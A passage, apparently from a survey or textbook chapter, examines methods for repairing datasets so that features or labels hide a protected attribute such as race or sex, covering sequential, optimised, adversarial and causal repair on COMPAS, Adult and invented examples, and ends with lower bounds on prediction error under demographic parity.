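Johndrow and Lum applied the method to the COMPAS data, with race as S and re-arrest within two years as Y. They repaired age, the number of adult prior offences, three counts of juvenile charges and sex, in that order. They modelled age with its observed distribution within each racial group, the counts with regressions that allow for many zeros, and sex with a logistic regression. Because the tied values require random draws, they made 50 repaired datasets and averaged the predictions.

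A random forest had an AUC of 0.72 on the original features without race and 0.71 on the repaired ones. The commercial COMPAS tool, which also uses a long questionnaire, had an AUC of 0.70. After repair, the distributions of predicted risk were nearly identical across races. Johndrow and Lum then labelled everyone with a predicted risk above 50% as high risk. The table gives each percentage before and after repair.

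| Group | Labelled high risk | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 47% → 40% | 28% → 23% | 67% → 66% |
| White | 25% → 39% | 14% → 28% | 69% → 65% |
| Hispanic | 27% → 42% | 15% → 28% | 72% → 70% |

Repair brought the shares of each group labelled high risk within three percentage points of each other. It also narrowed the differences in false positive rates, but mostly because the rates for white and Hispanic defendants roughly doubled. The high-risk label became less consistent across races. Before repair, 71% of African American and 64% of white defendants with that label were re-arrested, compared with 73% and 54% afterwards. The small fall in AUC does not reflect these changes.

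Whether the extra false positives are real errors depends on how accurate the labels are. Johndrow and Lum argue that police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, and that no reliable data exist to correct for this. They therefore assume that average criminality does not differ by race. A reader who rejects that assumption will see the extra false positives as real errors caused by the repair. A reader who accepts it must also assume that re-arrest is an unbiased measure of reoffending within each race, an assumption Johndrow and Lum state in their 2017 preprint.

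The difference in AUC is too small to mean much. In an earlier analysis of the same data, Lum and Johndrow's *A statistical framework for fair predictive algorithms* (2016) reported an AUC of 0.71 before repair and 0.72 after.

### Errors in the conditional models

The proof of independence assumes that the producer knows every conditional distribution. In practice, the producer has to estimate them, which gets harder with each feature. The sixth step in the recidivism study required a model of how sex depended on race and five repaired features. If an early model is wrong, the feature it produces still depends on S, and no later step corrects it.

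Johndrow and Lum checked their models by plotting the estimated ranks for each race, which should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and by measuring the association between every pair of repaired columns, including race. The ranks were approximately even and most associations were close to zero. In the 2016 analysis, the model for one of the juvenile counts had failed a formal test of whether the ranks were evenly spread.

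These checks can miss a serious leak. Suppose the producer models the second test score with a single slope for both sexes, when the true slopes are 0.5 and −0.5. If the groups are the same size, the estimated slope is zero and the repair changes nothing. Each score would still have evenly spread ranks within each sex and no association with sex, but an auditor with both scores would identify a person's sex correctly two-thirds of the time. Letting the slope differ by sex, which statisticians call an interaction, would fix this. Johndrow and Lum warn about missing interactions, but the predictors they list for their own models include none between race and the repaired features. Training an auditor to predict race from all six repaired columns would have been a stronger test.

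He et al. object that the amount of data sequential repair needs grows exponentially with the number of protected attributes, because ten binary attributes define 1,024 groups. This would be true if the producer estimated a separate distribution for every group, but Johndrow and Lum use regression to share information between groups, which also lets them protect a continuous attribute such as parental income. Their repair then depends on modeling correctly how the attributes combine. Linear decorrelation has the same difficulty. If the producer enters race and sex as separate columns without an interaction, a feature's average for Black women can still differ from its average for white men after full repair.

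## Optimised and learned transformations

Regression-based repair hides only the dependence that its models describe. A data producer can instead specify goals for the altered data and have a computer search for a transformation that meets them. Convex optimisation finds the best transformation, but only for tables with few possible combinations of values. Neural networks can handle more columns, but training them is not guaranteed to hide S.

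### Choosing a random mapping by optimisation

Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, give every possible record a probability of turning into each other possible record. Their method can change labels as well as features, so it goes beyond repair. Write Ỹ for the altered label. The producer chooses the probabilities P(x̃, ỹ | s, x, y) that minimise

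Δ(P(X̃, Ỹ), P(X, Y)),

where Δ measures the distance between two distributions, such as total variation. The choice must satisfy two constraints. The first limits discrimination in the altered labels:

|P(Ỹ = y | S = s) / P(Ỹ = y | S = s′) − 1| ≤ ε for every label y and every pair of groups s and s′.

The second limits the expected change to each record, where the producer decides the cost δ of every possible change:

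E[δ((x, y), (X̃, Ỹ)) | S = s, X = x, Y = y] ≤ c for every s, x and y.

Without the second constraint, the producer could replace each person's record with a random draw from the original file. The overall distribution would stay the same and the labels would be independent of S, but the records would no longer describe the people they belonged to. For suitable choices of Δ, the problem is convex, so standard software can find the best solution.

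Suppose a lender has records of 100 women and 100 men, with one feature, weekly hours. Changing a label carries a penalty of 1, and the expected penalty for any record may not exceed 0.25. The table shows the numbers before and after applying one optimal solution for ε = 0.

| Hours | Label | Women | Men | Total before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Defaulted | 40 → 35 | 20 → 25 | 60 |
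| Short | Repaid | 20 → 25 | 20 → 15 | 40 |
| Long | Defaulted | 20 → 15 | 20 → 25 | 40 |
| Long | Repaid | 20 → 25 | 40 → 35 | 60 |

Ten women who defaulted now count as having repaid, and ten men who repaid now count as having defaulted. The recorded repayment rate is 50% for both sexes, and the totals have not changed, so Δ is zero. If the limit on expected cost were 0.1, the lender could change only six labels in each group. This would give rates of 46% for women and 54% for men, and no solution would exist for ε below about 0.17.

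Nobody's hours changed, so hours still predict sex as well as they did before. A lender that accepts everyone with long hours still accepts 40% of women and 60% of men. Calmon and colleagues' guarantee covers the average prediction in each group, not decisions made with a cut-off. It also assumes that the model receives S as an input. For models that are not allowed to use S, they add the condition that Ỹ depends on S only through X̃, which makes the problem non-convex.

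### Results on COMPAS and Adult

Calmon and colleagues applied the method to about 5,000 COMPAS records, using age, prior offences and charge severity as features. They made it almost impossible for the mapping to change "not re-arrested" to "re-arrested". With ε = 0.1, the recorded re-arrest rates changed as follows.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| African American women | 39.3% | 39.3% |
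| White women | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| African American men | 59.3% | 40.4% |
| White men | 43.0% | 40.4% |

To produce this result, the mapping had to delete the recorded re-arrests of nearly a third of the African American men who had one. (With the stated cost of 2 for this change, it could have deleted at most a quarter, so the experiment probably used a lower cost.) A model trained on the altered data therefore predicts something other than recorded re-arrest. Whether that is an improvement depends on how biased the arrests were.

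In the conference version, *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, Calmon and colleagues tested logistic regression and random forests against the original labels. New applicants have no label yet, so the mapping for the test records averages over the labels each person might have, given their features and S. On both COMPAS and Adult, the difference between the groups' average predictions fell to near the chosen ε, further than when the researchers only deleted S. AUC also fell, and on COMPAS it fell more than with an earlier method by Zemel and co-authors. Calmon and colleagues attribute this larger drop to the limits their own method sets on how records may change.

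One NeurIPS reviewer of *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (2017) observed that the loss of AUC was much larger than the difference between the two types of classifier, and doubted that the method was practical. Another objected that Calmon and colleagues had not tuned Zemel's method, so the comparison does not establish which method is better.

The method also scales badly. The COMPAS features allow 18 combinations, and with two labels and four groups the method already requires 5,184 probabilities. Twenty yes-or-no columns allow more than a million combinations, most of which would never occur in a dataset the size of Adult. A referee pointed out that the number of records needed for the guarantee grows exponentially with the number of such columns. Calmon and colleagues suggest grouping similar records first. The producer must also set a penalty for every kind of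 change. Gambs (2022), in *Fair mapping*, considers this difficult because people often do not fully understand how the attributes are related.

### Training a network against an auditor

A neural network can learn a transformation without a list of every possible record. Aïvodji, Bidet and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial training approach for local data debiasing*, call their system GANSan. One network, the sanitizer, alters the records, and a second, the auditor, tries to recover S from the result. The sanitizer's training combines two goals:

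α(½ − BER) + (1 − α) × (average change to the record).

Here α sets the weight on hiding S. It plays a similar part to the repair level λ, but α = 1 does not guarantee full repair. On Adult, with sex as S, one training step works like this:

1. The sanitizer receives 100 records, including sex and income, together with some random noise. It outputs altered records without the sex column.
2. The auditor guesses each person's sex from the altered records. Suppose its BER is 0.30.
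3. The training program adjusts the sanitizer's weights slightly to reduce the loss. With α = 0.9875 and an average change of 0.1, the first term is 0.198 and the second is 0.001, so hiding sex dominates. If the auditor relies on "Wife" in the relationship column, for instance, the sanitizer may start to replace that value.
4. The auditor trains on 50 batches of newly altered records, so that it can find whatever group information is left.

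The program repeats these steps until it has gone through the dataset 40 times. Because each network's task changes whenever the other improves, training may never converge. In early experiments the sanitizer gave everyone the same profile, which hides sex perfectly but makes the data useless. Aïvodji and colleagues largely prevented this by calculating a separate loss for each column and updating the sanitizer on each loss in turn. They also had to take logarithms of capital gains and losses, because otherwise the sanitizer set both columns to zero for everyone.

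Another weakness is that the loss keeps falling as BER rises above 0.5. As Gambs explains, a BER of 1 gives no protection when there are two groups, because anyone can reverse the auditor's guesses.

### What GANSan hid and what it kept

Aïvodji and colleagues tested the altered data with three new auditors, then trained the same types of model to predict the original income labels. These are the results for Adult at α = 0.9875.

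| Model | BER for sex | Accuracy for sex | Accuracy for income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.16 → 0.48 | 85.3% → 68.4% | 86.3% → 91.2% |
| Neural network | 0.18 → 0.48 | 84.2% → 68.0% | 83.8% → 91.4% |
| Support vector machine | 0.14 → 0.47 | 82.6% → 54.9% | 77.6% → 84.9% |

The auditors did little better than chance, but the researchers had used the same three types of auditor to choose which version of the sanitizer to keep, so a different type might recover more group information. The results on German Credit, with age as S, were worse. Even at the strongest reported setting, a support vector machine reached a BER of 0.32, so the total variation distance between the groups was still at least 0.35.

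Aïvodji and colleagues suggest that income accuracy rises when sex is hidden because GANSan makes people's profiles more consistent with their incomes. The sanitizer receives the income label as an input, even for test records, so it can write information about the label into the other columns. The 91% accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would predict the income of someone whose income is unknown.

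This also undermines a use the researchers emphasise, in which job applicants alter their own profiles before sending them to an employer, because the sanitizer would need to know the hiring decision before the employer made it.

The fairness results were mixed. With gradient boosting, the gap between the sexes in the rate of high-income predictions fell from 17 percentage points to 5, but the gap in true positive rates rose from 8 points to 15. Gradient boosting trained on altered records and labels was 72% accurate on the original ones, less than the 75% it would get by predicting a low income for everyone.

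GANSan keeps the Adult dataset's columns, but the values in them don't always make sense together. In one person's record, the highest qualification changed from a high-school diploma to a doctorate, while the numerical education column fell from 9, the code for a high-school diploma, to 7.7. The same record changed from self-employed to working without pay, and from Asian or Pacific Islander to Black. This record is among the most heavily altered, and others hardly changed. A low average change can hide such cases, and an analyst who studied education in the altered file could draw false conclusions.

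### Moving one group to the other's distribution

Gambs's method, Fair Mapping, is meant to keep records realistic by moving the protected groups onto the privileged group's distribution, which already exists in the data, while leaving the privileged group's records unchanged. Models trained on the original data should then work on the altered records without retraining, because those records resemble the training data.

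Fair Mapping trains its transformation with four losses. The first penalises changes to the privileged group's records. The second is low when a classifier trained on the original data assigns the altered records to the privileged group. The third is the Wasserstein distance between the altered records and the privileged group's, as estimated by another network. The fourth increases as an auditor gets better at telling the groups apart.

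The auditor is necessary because realistic records can still reveal the group. Suppose chief executives' records form two clusters and the transformation moves every nurse into one of them. Each nurse's record looks like a chief executive's, but anyone in the other cluster must be a chief executive. Gambs also found that without the first loss, the transformation tended to give many people the same profile.

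Unlike GANSan, Fair Mapping does not need S when it alters a new record. But this conflicts with leaving privileged people's records unchanged. In the invented bank's file, every combination of occupation and hours includes both women and men, so a transformation that does not use sex and changes no man's record cannot change any woman's record. Where the groups overlap, Fair Mapping must alter some privileged people's records or leave some group information in place.

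### Prototypes and other learned codes

Many other methods do not try to produce readable records. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel et al., 2013) replaces each record with its probabilities of belonging to a set of prototypes, typical points learned from the data. With three prototypes, a borrower's record might become (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Training balances three goals: each prototype should have the same average probability in both groups, the original record should be recoverable from the probabilities, and the probabilities should predict Y.

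As with linear decorrelation, equal averages do not make the codes independent of S. If every woman's code were (0.5, 0.5) and the men were evenly split between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the codes would reveal everyone's sex. The producer could remove this leak by drawing one prototype at random for each person, using the probabilities in their code, and releasing only that prototype. Gambs notes that using fewer prototypes may hide S better but makes the original records harder to reconstruct.

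Later methods, such as the one in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, replace prototypes with a neural network that turns each record into a list of numbers and trains against an auditor. The network can combine information from all the columns and doesn't have to produce a plausible occupation or age. But a loan officer cannot interpret these numbers, and a model that expects the original columns cannot use them.

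Aïvodji and colleagues compare GANSan's 91% accuracy in predicting income on Adult with 78% for Zemel's method and 82.5% for an early adversarial code. The comparison is unreliable because GANSan uses the label, so it does not show that keeping the original columns improves prediction.

### Repair for a single task

All these methods except Calmon's try to hide S from every possible auditor. Sohn and colleagues argue that this is stricter than necessary when the producer knows which label users will predict. They start from the fact that processing data cannot raise the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi correlation, ρ. For any function u,

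ρ(u(X̃), S) ≤ ρ(X̃, S),

so predictions can be independent of S even when the features are not.

Full repair need not reduce accuracy on the task. A producer with a repayment score independent of sex could release that score as the only column, and the released data would be independent of sex and just as useful for predicting repayment. The case for a loss of accuracy is stronger when the producer also limits how much each feature may change, because full repair then uses some of the permitted change on patterns unrelated to the task.

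Sohn and colleagues' method trains a transformation to minimise

E[ℓ(Ỹ, h(X̃))] + w ρ(h(X̃), S),

subject to limits on the changes to X and Y. Here ℓ is the prediction loss, w is the weight on fairness, and h is whichever model best predicts Ỹ from X̃. In each step, the program first trains h for accuracy alone, then trains another network to estimate ρ, and finally adjusts the transformation. The features' transformation uses X and S but not Y, so it cannot leak the label as GANSan's can. The producer can set the limit on label changes to zero, which makes the method a form of repair.

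Leaving the data unchanged is always an option, so the best transformation cannot have a higher total than the original data. Therefore, ρ falls by at least the increase in prediction loss divided by w.

### What the producer can promise users

Users will train their own models instead of h, and Sohn and colleagues also prove a bound for these. A user's improvement in ρ is at least the producer's improvement minus three terms:

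- how much more the producer's predictions depended on S than the user's did on the original data
- √(2 − 2r), where r is the correlation (again in the sense of ρ) between the two models' predictions on the altered data
- a term that grows with the permitted changes and with the difference in accuracy between the two models on the original data, divided by w.

The second term can be large, for example 0.45 when r is 0.9. In the invented bank's file, ρ between the features and sex is 0.51, so ρ between any model's predictions and sex cannot start higher than that. Even if the producer reduced ρ to zero, the bound would guarantee this user an improvement of at most 0.06. The proof also assumes that the producer's family of models includes the user's, and that small changes in the features cause only small changes in predictions. Sohn and colleagues acknowledge that decision trees may not satisfy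 the second assumption.

They tested the method on Adult and two ACS tasks, with five types of user model. It generally offered a slightly better tradeoff between AUC and demographic parity than four other methods that alter or reweight training data. Methods that constrain a model's training did slightly better still.

These experiments don't isolate the advantage of the narrower target, because the four competing methods differ from Sohn and colleagues' method in many other ways. In a simulated example, their method balances accuracy and fairness better than the repairs of Feldman and del Barrio, but it also changes the labels, which the other two don't.

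Changing labels can also make accuracy look better than it is. In a task predicting public health insurance coverage, allowing label changes raised a random forest's AUC from 0.73 to 0.82 at the smallest limit on feature changes. This increase was measured against the altered labels, so it doesn't mean the model became better at predicting who has coverage.

An experiment on photographs gives better evidence that the fairness gains carry over to models that users train on the altered data. Sohn and colleagues altered images of faces to make predictions of blond hair fairer to men and women, then trained a smaller network on the altered images. The network's departure from equalized odds, on their scale, fell from 0.34 to about 0.11. An earlier method that alters images to suit a single fixed model improved that model's fairness but not the smaller network's. Large changes can make the faces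 look distorted.

### What a narrower target leaves exposed

Suppose every woman in a dataset is a clerk and every man is a repair worker. Half of each sex work short hours and half work long hours, and repayment depends only on hours. The best repayment predictions are already independent of sex, so the features don't need altering for that task. But occupation still reveals everyone's sex. An employer who used the same dataset to recruit repair workers would find only men, and a lender who wanted to reject women could easily do so.

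Khodadadian, Ghassami and Kiyavash (2021), in *Impact of Data Processing on Fairness in Supervised Learning*, repair features for one classifier that is already in use. They choose a random mapping that brings the classifier as close as possible to equalized odds without exceeding a limit on its errors. Finding this mapping is a convex problem. They prove that the repair can replace any correction made to the classifier's decisions afterwards, provided the classifier is certain to accept one possible record and certain to reject another. The repair gives each applicant one of those two records, so the classifier makes the corrected decisions. The repaired features then contain only the decision, which makes them useless for anything else.

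Sohn and colleagues answer that repairing data can still help when an organisation cannot change an old model, or when the producer doubts that users will try to be fair. Their bound covers users who train an accurate model for the intended label, but not those who deliberately look for S or predict a different label. In a public release, where the producer controls neither the users nor their tasks, protecting against both requires the extra changes that full repair makes to the data.

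## Causal repair of selected group differences

Full repair removes every difference between the groups, including those that a decision-maker might have good reason to use. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44.3% of the men who applied to its graduate programmes and 34.6% of the women. Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) recount in *Capuchin* that women tended to apply to departments with lower acceptance rates, and that within departments the figures slightly favoured women. If applicants choose their departments freely, a university might reasonably want to keep the difference due to department choice and remove only the others, which is what causal repair methods try to do.

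### Admissible and inadmissible features

A hypothetical university has two departments and 200 applicants, 100 women and 100 men. Its admissions staff do not see applicants' sex, but they favour people who play a team sport.

| Department | Team sport | Sex | Applicants | Admitted | Admitted after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Yes | Women | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Engineering | No | Women | 15 | 6 | 9 |
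| Engineering | Yes | Men | 45 | 36 | 27 |
| Engineering | No | Men | 35 | 14 | 21 |
| English | Yes | Women | 30 | 18 | 9 |
| English | No | Women | 50 | 5 | 15 |
| English | Yes | Men | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| English | No | Men | 10 | 1 | 3 |

The university admits 33% of the women and 57% of the men. A causal graph shows how this could happen. It has an arrow from one feature to another if the first helps to cause the second. One path runs from sex to department to admission, because women mostly apply to English, which has fewer places per applicant. Another runs from sex to team sport to admission. There is no direct arrow from sex to admission.

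An admissible feature is one through which the protected attribute S may legitimately affect the decision. Here the university counts department as admissible and team sport as inadmissible. Salimi and colleagues call a decision rule justifiably fair if S has no effect on the decision once someone fixes the admissible features. Formally, for every set of features K that includes all the admissible ones,

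P(Ŷ = 1 | do(S = 0), do(K = k)) = P(Ŷ = 1 | do(S = 1), do(K = k)),

where "do" means setting a value from outside instead of observing it. A rule meets this definition if every path from S to the decision passes through an admissible feature.

### Capuchin

Capuchin, the system that Salimi and colleagues built, needs only the list of admissible features, with no causal graph. Write X_A for the admissible features and X_I for the inadmissible ones. Capuchin changes the training data until the label Y is independent of S and X_I among people with the same X_A:

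P(Y = 1 | X_A, X_I, S) = P(Y = 1 | X_A).

Salimi and colleagues prove that a classifier trained on such data is justifiably fair if it closely reproduces the label's probabilities.

The last column of the table comes from independent coupling, the simplest of Capuchin's methods. It gives every row its department's overall admission rate, which is 60% in engineering and 30% in English. Capuchin does this by deleting 44 records and inserting 44 others. For example, it replaces one record of an admitted woman in engineering who plays a sport with a record of a rejected one. After the repair, 36% of women and 54% of men are admitted, and the remaining gap comes entirely from department.

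A second method represents each department's counts as a table, with a row for each combination of S and X_I and a column for each label. Within a department, the label is independent of S and X_I exactly when the rows are proportional, so the method searches for the closest table with proportional rows.

The third looks for the fewest insertions and deletions. Suppose a department's file contains admitted athletes, rejected athletes and admitted non-athletes, but no rejected non-athletes. Ignoring how often each kind of record occurs, Capuchin could insert the missing kind or delete the admitted non-athletes. It turns these choices into logical constraints and passes them to a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies the compulsory constraints while breaking as few of the optional ones ("keep this record") as possible. To account for frequencies, it first numbers identical records so that each counts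 separately. Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, but Capuchin can work on each department separately.

This repair does not hide applicants' sex. Guessing sex from department alone is right for 80% of the invented applicants, both before and after the repair. Capuchin changes how the label relates to the features but leaves the features as informative about S as they were, so it is not repair in the sense used so far. One benefit is that users can apply their models to new applicants' raw records.

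Exact enforcement also has little advantage over deleting the inadmissible columns. After the repair above, the best prediction is 60% for engineering and 30% for English, the same as a model trained on department alone would predict. On Adult, Capuchin's repairs gave much higher accuracy than deletion, but *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), a later overview, attributes this to the repairs enforcing the independence only approximately. Salimi and colleagues' better argument against deletion is that a data release may have to include every column.

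In that experiment they treated marital status as inadmissible and features such as occupation, education and hours as admissible. They measured discrimination by comparing women's and men's odds of a positive prediction among people with the same admissible features. A partial MaxSAT repair removed almost half of the discrimination and lowered accuracy by 1%. The remaining discrimination generally favoured women.

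Salimi and colleagues also compared Capuchin with Feldman's and Calmon's methods. On a simplified version of COMPAS, those two methods brought the racial groups' overall rates closer together but increased the differences between racial groups among people with similar convictions and charges, although not always significantly. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two methods because they are designed to alter new records as well as training data, and Salimi and colleagues altered only the training data.

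### Fair data adaptation

In *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, Plečko and Meinshausen (2019) change features to match an estimate of what each person's record would have been in a chosen baseline group. They leave that group's records unchanged. Admissible features, which they call "resolving variables", keep their original values. The method recomputes the other features in causal order, using quantile mapping among people who have the same values for each feature's causes.

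Suppose the university also records weekly hours of sport, X₁, and an interviewer's rating for leadership, X₂. Sex affects both, and hours affect the rating. With men as the baseline, a woman's new values satisfy

F(x̃₁ | S = 1) = F(x₁ | S = 0),

F(x̃₂ | X₁ = x̃₁, S = 1) = F(x₂ | X₁ = x₁, S = 0),

where F is the share of people with that value or less. Say women average 4 hours and men 6, with a standard deviation of 2. Ratings average 40 + 4X₁ for women and 50 + 4X₁ for men, with a standard deviation of 10 around those averages. A woman with 5 hours and a rating of 65 is half a standard deviation above what the model expects on both. Her hours become 7 and her rating becomes 83. If the university counted hours as admissible, they would stay at 5 and her rating would become 75.

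Johndrow and Lum's sequential repair also conditions on earlier features, but it makes the repaired columns independent of one another, whereas fair data adaptation keeps the relationships found in the baseline group.

Features with few values require random draws. If the university decided that department was inadmissible after all, each woman who applied to English would have a 75% chance of being listed as an engineering applicant in the adapted file, because 80% of men but only 20% of women applied to engineering.

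The method also adapts the training labels. Otherwise a model could use an admissible feature to restore the difference that adaptation removed. For instance, if past admissions favoured men because of sport, a model trained on adapted sport and original labels could give extra credit for applying to engineering, since most of those applicants are men. Plečko and Meinshausen offer the alternative of training on the original data and adapting only the new applicants' features. Either way, the university needs to know each new applicant's sex.

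The claim about individuals assumes that a person would have had the same rank in the other group, which nobody can test. If this assumption is false, the method still guarantees fairness between groups, which means demographic parity when there are no admissible features. But this guarantee requires the correct causal graph, with no unrecorded common causes. If the graph omitted the arrow between the earlier pair of test scores, for example, the method would adapt each score separately, and the pair would reveal as much about group membership as before.

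On COMPAS, with white defendants as the baseline, the method lowered one non-white man's count of prior offences from 17 to 13 and another's from 20 to 11. Plečko and Meinshausen acknowledge that the choice of baseline is somewhat arbitrary. Choosing the white group leads the model to predict less reoffending for everyone than choosing the Black group would. They suggest averaging the predictions made with each baseline.

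### CausalPre

Like Capuchin, *CausalPre* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2025) doesn't require a known causal graph, but it is designed to handle more columns and distort the data less. The user still has to classify each column as protected, admissible, inadmissible or unrelated. The method also assumes faithfulness, meaning that two features are statistically independent only if the underlying causal graph implies it, never because causal paths happen to cancel out.

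CausalPre's target is

P(S, X) × P(Y | permitted features),

where the permitted features are the admissible and unrelated ones. For the invented university, this is the same distribution as in the last column of the table. With dozens of columns, P(S, X) has too many combinations to estimate directly, so CausalPre divides the columns into small overlapping groups that share as much information as possible. It draws new values for one group after another and finally draws a label using the permitted features most strongly associated with it. A row in the output therefore no longer describes a particular person.

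Zheng and colleagues trained three types of classifier on the altered data and tested them on unaltered records. On Census-KDD, which has 196,130 records and 28 columns, discrimination among people with the same admissible features fell by 77% for logistic regression, 69% for a random forest and 59% for a neural network. AUC fell by less than 0.7%. On Adult, AUC averaged 1.67% higher than with Capuchin's matrix method, with similar or better fairness. On COMPAS, the results were close to those of OTClean, a method that enforces similar independence conditions using optimal transport.

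The reductions are well short of 100%, even though the target distribution satisfies the fairness condition exactly. Zheng and colleagues explain that stronger models pick up more accidental correlations. A classifier is guaranteed to be justifiably fair only if it learns the target probabilities accurately, and real classifiers only approximate them.

### When a feature mixes legitimate and group-related information

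Some features are hard to classify as admissible or inadmissible. A postcode may reveal race, but it may also show that a borrower lives in a town whose only large factory is about to close. Treating the postcode as inadmissible discards the economic information, while treating it as admissible lets race affect the decision. In *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space*, Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2026) try to separate the two kinds of information in such features with a system called LatentPre.

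LatentPre assumes that a hidden attribute, independent of S, affects both the mixed features and the label. At the university, playing a team sport might partly reflect persistence, which also helps students succeed. The system first uses statistical tests to find the inadmissible features directly linked to the label. It divides these into two sets and removes the direct links between the sets, because otherwise the data might not determine the hidden attribute. Using expectation-maximisation, it then alternates between estimating each person's hidden value and re-estimating how that value relates to the features and label. Finally, it draws a new table from the fitted model and deletes the hidden column. Like CausalPre, it does not need the full causal graph.

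To test this, Zheng and colleagues reclassified one useful feature in Adult, one in COMPAS and six in Census-KDD as inadmissible. In a second test, they deleted useful features instead.

| Dataset | Reclassified: fall in discrimination | Fall in AUC | Deleted: fall in discrimination | Fall in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80% | 0.2% | 75% | 0.4% |
| COMPAS | 46% | 0.5% | 50% | 0.3% |
| Census-KDD | 77% | 4.2% | 83% | 2.6% |

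The hidden attribute contributed to these results. Allowing the attribute six values instead of one raised a neural network's AUC by 14.66% on the Adult dataset with reclassified features. Zheng and colleagues attribute the weaker fairness results on COMPAS to the dataset's small size and to the strong correlation between useful and protected information.

They also found no detectable dependence between the hidden attribute and sex or race. But users never receive the hidden attribute, so they must infer it from features that S also affects. Suppose the hidden attribute is persistence, half of each sex is persistent, and 80% of persistent students graduate compared with 40% of the others. Then 60% of each sex graduates. Suppose also that 50% of persistent women and 10% of other women play a sport, compared with 90% of persistent men and 50% of other men. A model that uses only sport predicts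 a 68% chance of graduating for players and 52% for everyone else, so a university that admits applicants with a prediction above 60% takes 30% of the women and 70% of the men. If the model also uses sex, its average prediction is 60% for each sex, but it predicts 73% for a woman who plays and 66% for a man who plays. The independence of the hidden attribute therefore does not by itself make a user's decisions fair.

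### The dispute over legitimate differences

Causal repair can create unfairness when the data omit a cause. Salimi and colleagues describe a college that admits exactly the qualified applicants, who make up half of each sex. With 100 applicants of each sex, the figures could look like this.

| Department | Women admitted | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 of 50 | 10 of 10 |
| B | 10 of 50 | 40 of 90 |

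Women are admitted at lower rates than men in both departments, but only because qualified women and men chose departments differently. If the dataset does not record qualifications, a repair that equalises admission rates within each department would change the overall rates to about 60% for women and 40% for men, although the true rate is 50% for both.

Different causal graphs can fit the same records equally well, so more data would not necessarily reveal the right one. For example, a correlation between sport and department could mean that sport influences the choice of department or that applicants take up a sport to suit the department. Fair data adaptation would recompute the features in a different order for each graph.

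Even a correct causal graph does not determine which features are admissible. Plečko and Meinshausen treat department choice as admissible only because, they argue, everyone is free to choose. Someone who thinks that schools steer girls away from engineering could accept the same graph and reject that argument. Whether a feature is admissible can also depend on the purpose of the decision. In their example, physical strength might be a legitimate criterion for a physical job but not for entry to an athletics training programme. A related question arises in discrimination law when an employer defends a requirement as a business necessity.

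Researchers disagree about COMPAS in the same way. Salimi and colleagues count prior convictions as admissible, whereas Plečko and Meinshausen's adaptation reduces them. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, as Johndrow and Lum argue, counting prior convictions as admissible carries that bias into the predictions. The fairness scores for Capuchin, CausalPre and LatentPre cannot show which choice is right, because they compare only people with the same admissible features. The invented university's repaired file would get a perfect score despite a disparate impact ratio of 0.67.

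Defenders of full independence can reply that an organisation could easily excuse a disparity by declaring its cause admissible. But full independence also depends on a judgement about legitimacy, because it treats every feature as inadmissible. If the invented university keeps its 90 places, each group's admission rate depends on which features are judged admissible.

| Admissible features | Women admitted | Men admitted |
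|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 45% |
| Department | 36% | 54% |
| Department and team sport | 33% | 57% |

A data producer who removes all group information chooses the first row, which is simpler to state and harder to manipulate than a list of admissible columns. The producer still has to explain why applicants' choice of department should not affect how many women and men the university admits.

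## Lower bounds on what removal costs

Full repair guarantees demographic parity for every user, so no model using the repaired data can predict perfectly if the groups' recorded base rates differ. Information theory sets a separate limit on how much of the original record can be preserved.

### The minimum error under demographic parity

Zhao and Gordon need only a few lines to prove the limit on predictions. Let qₛ be the base rate of group s, aₛ the share of the group that a classifier accepts, and eₛ its error rate in that group. If a classifier accepts more or fewer people than have a positive label, the difference must consist of errors, so

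|aₛ − qₛ| ≤ eₛ.

Under demographic parity, both groups have the same acceptance rate a. The distance from q₀ to q₁ is at most the distance from q₀ to a plus the distance from a to q₁, and therefore

|q₁ − q₀| ≤ |a − q₀| + |q₁ − a| ≤ e₀ + e₁.

In the version of Adult that Zhao and Gordon use, which leaves out records with missing values, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes. Under demographic parity, a classifier's error rates for men and women must therefore add up to at least 19.7%, so at least one must be 9.85% or more.

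The overall error rate weights each group by its share of the population, π₀ or π₁, so

π₀e₀ + π₁e₁ ≥ min(π₀, π₁) × |q₁ − q₀|.

Women make up 32.7% of this version of Adult, which gives a minimum overall error of 6.4%. A classifier given everyone's income could reach this minimum by accepting all the high earners and enough other women to raise the women's acceptance rate to 31.0%, so all its errors would be predictions about women. Zhao and Gordon warn that overall error can look small even when the smaller group's error is large. If women were 2% of the population, the minimum would be 0.4%, but 19.7% of them could still receive a wrong prediction.

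### Total error and added error

The theorem sets a minimum for total error, and most classifiers make many errors even without a parity requirement. Zhao and Gordon's unconstrained neural network had an overall error of 15.7% on Adult, and its error rates for the two groups added up to 27.5%. Both figures are already above the minimum, so the theorem does not imply that parity would make this network less accurate.

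Parity sometimes requires no loss of accuracy. Suppose a lender has no useful features, and the groups' base rates of repayment are 20% and 40%. The most accurate rule is to reject everyone, which already satisfies parity. Its error rates in the two groups add up to 60%, three times the lower bound of 20%.

Parity can also add error that the theorem's lower bound does not reflect. In the invented bank's file, with base rates of 56% and 72%, the theorem gives a minimum overall error of 8%. The most accurate rule was wrong for 31% of borrowers before repair and 36% after it. On the unrepaired file, the best rule with equal acceptance rates, even if it may use sex, is wrong for 34%. (One such rule accepts the 70 male full-time repair workers, the 60 women outside the top row, and ten women from the top row at random.) Parity itself therefore adds three percentage points of error, and this particular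 repair adds two more. Del Barrio and colleagues' transport bound gives a maximum for the added error, not a minimum.

### Approximate parity

If the acceptance rates differ, the same argument gives

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |q₁ − q₀| − |a₁ − a₀|.

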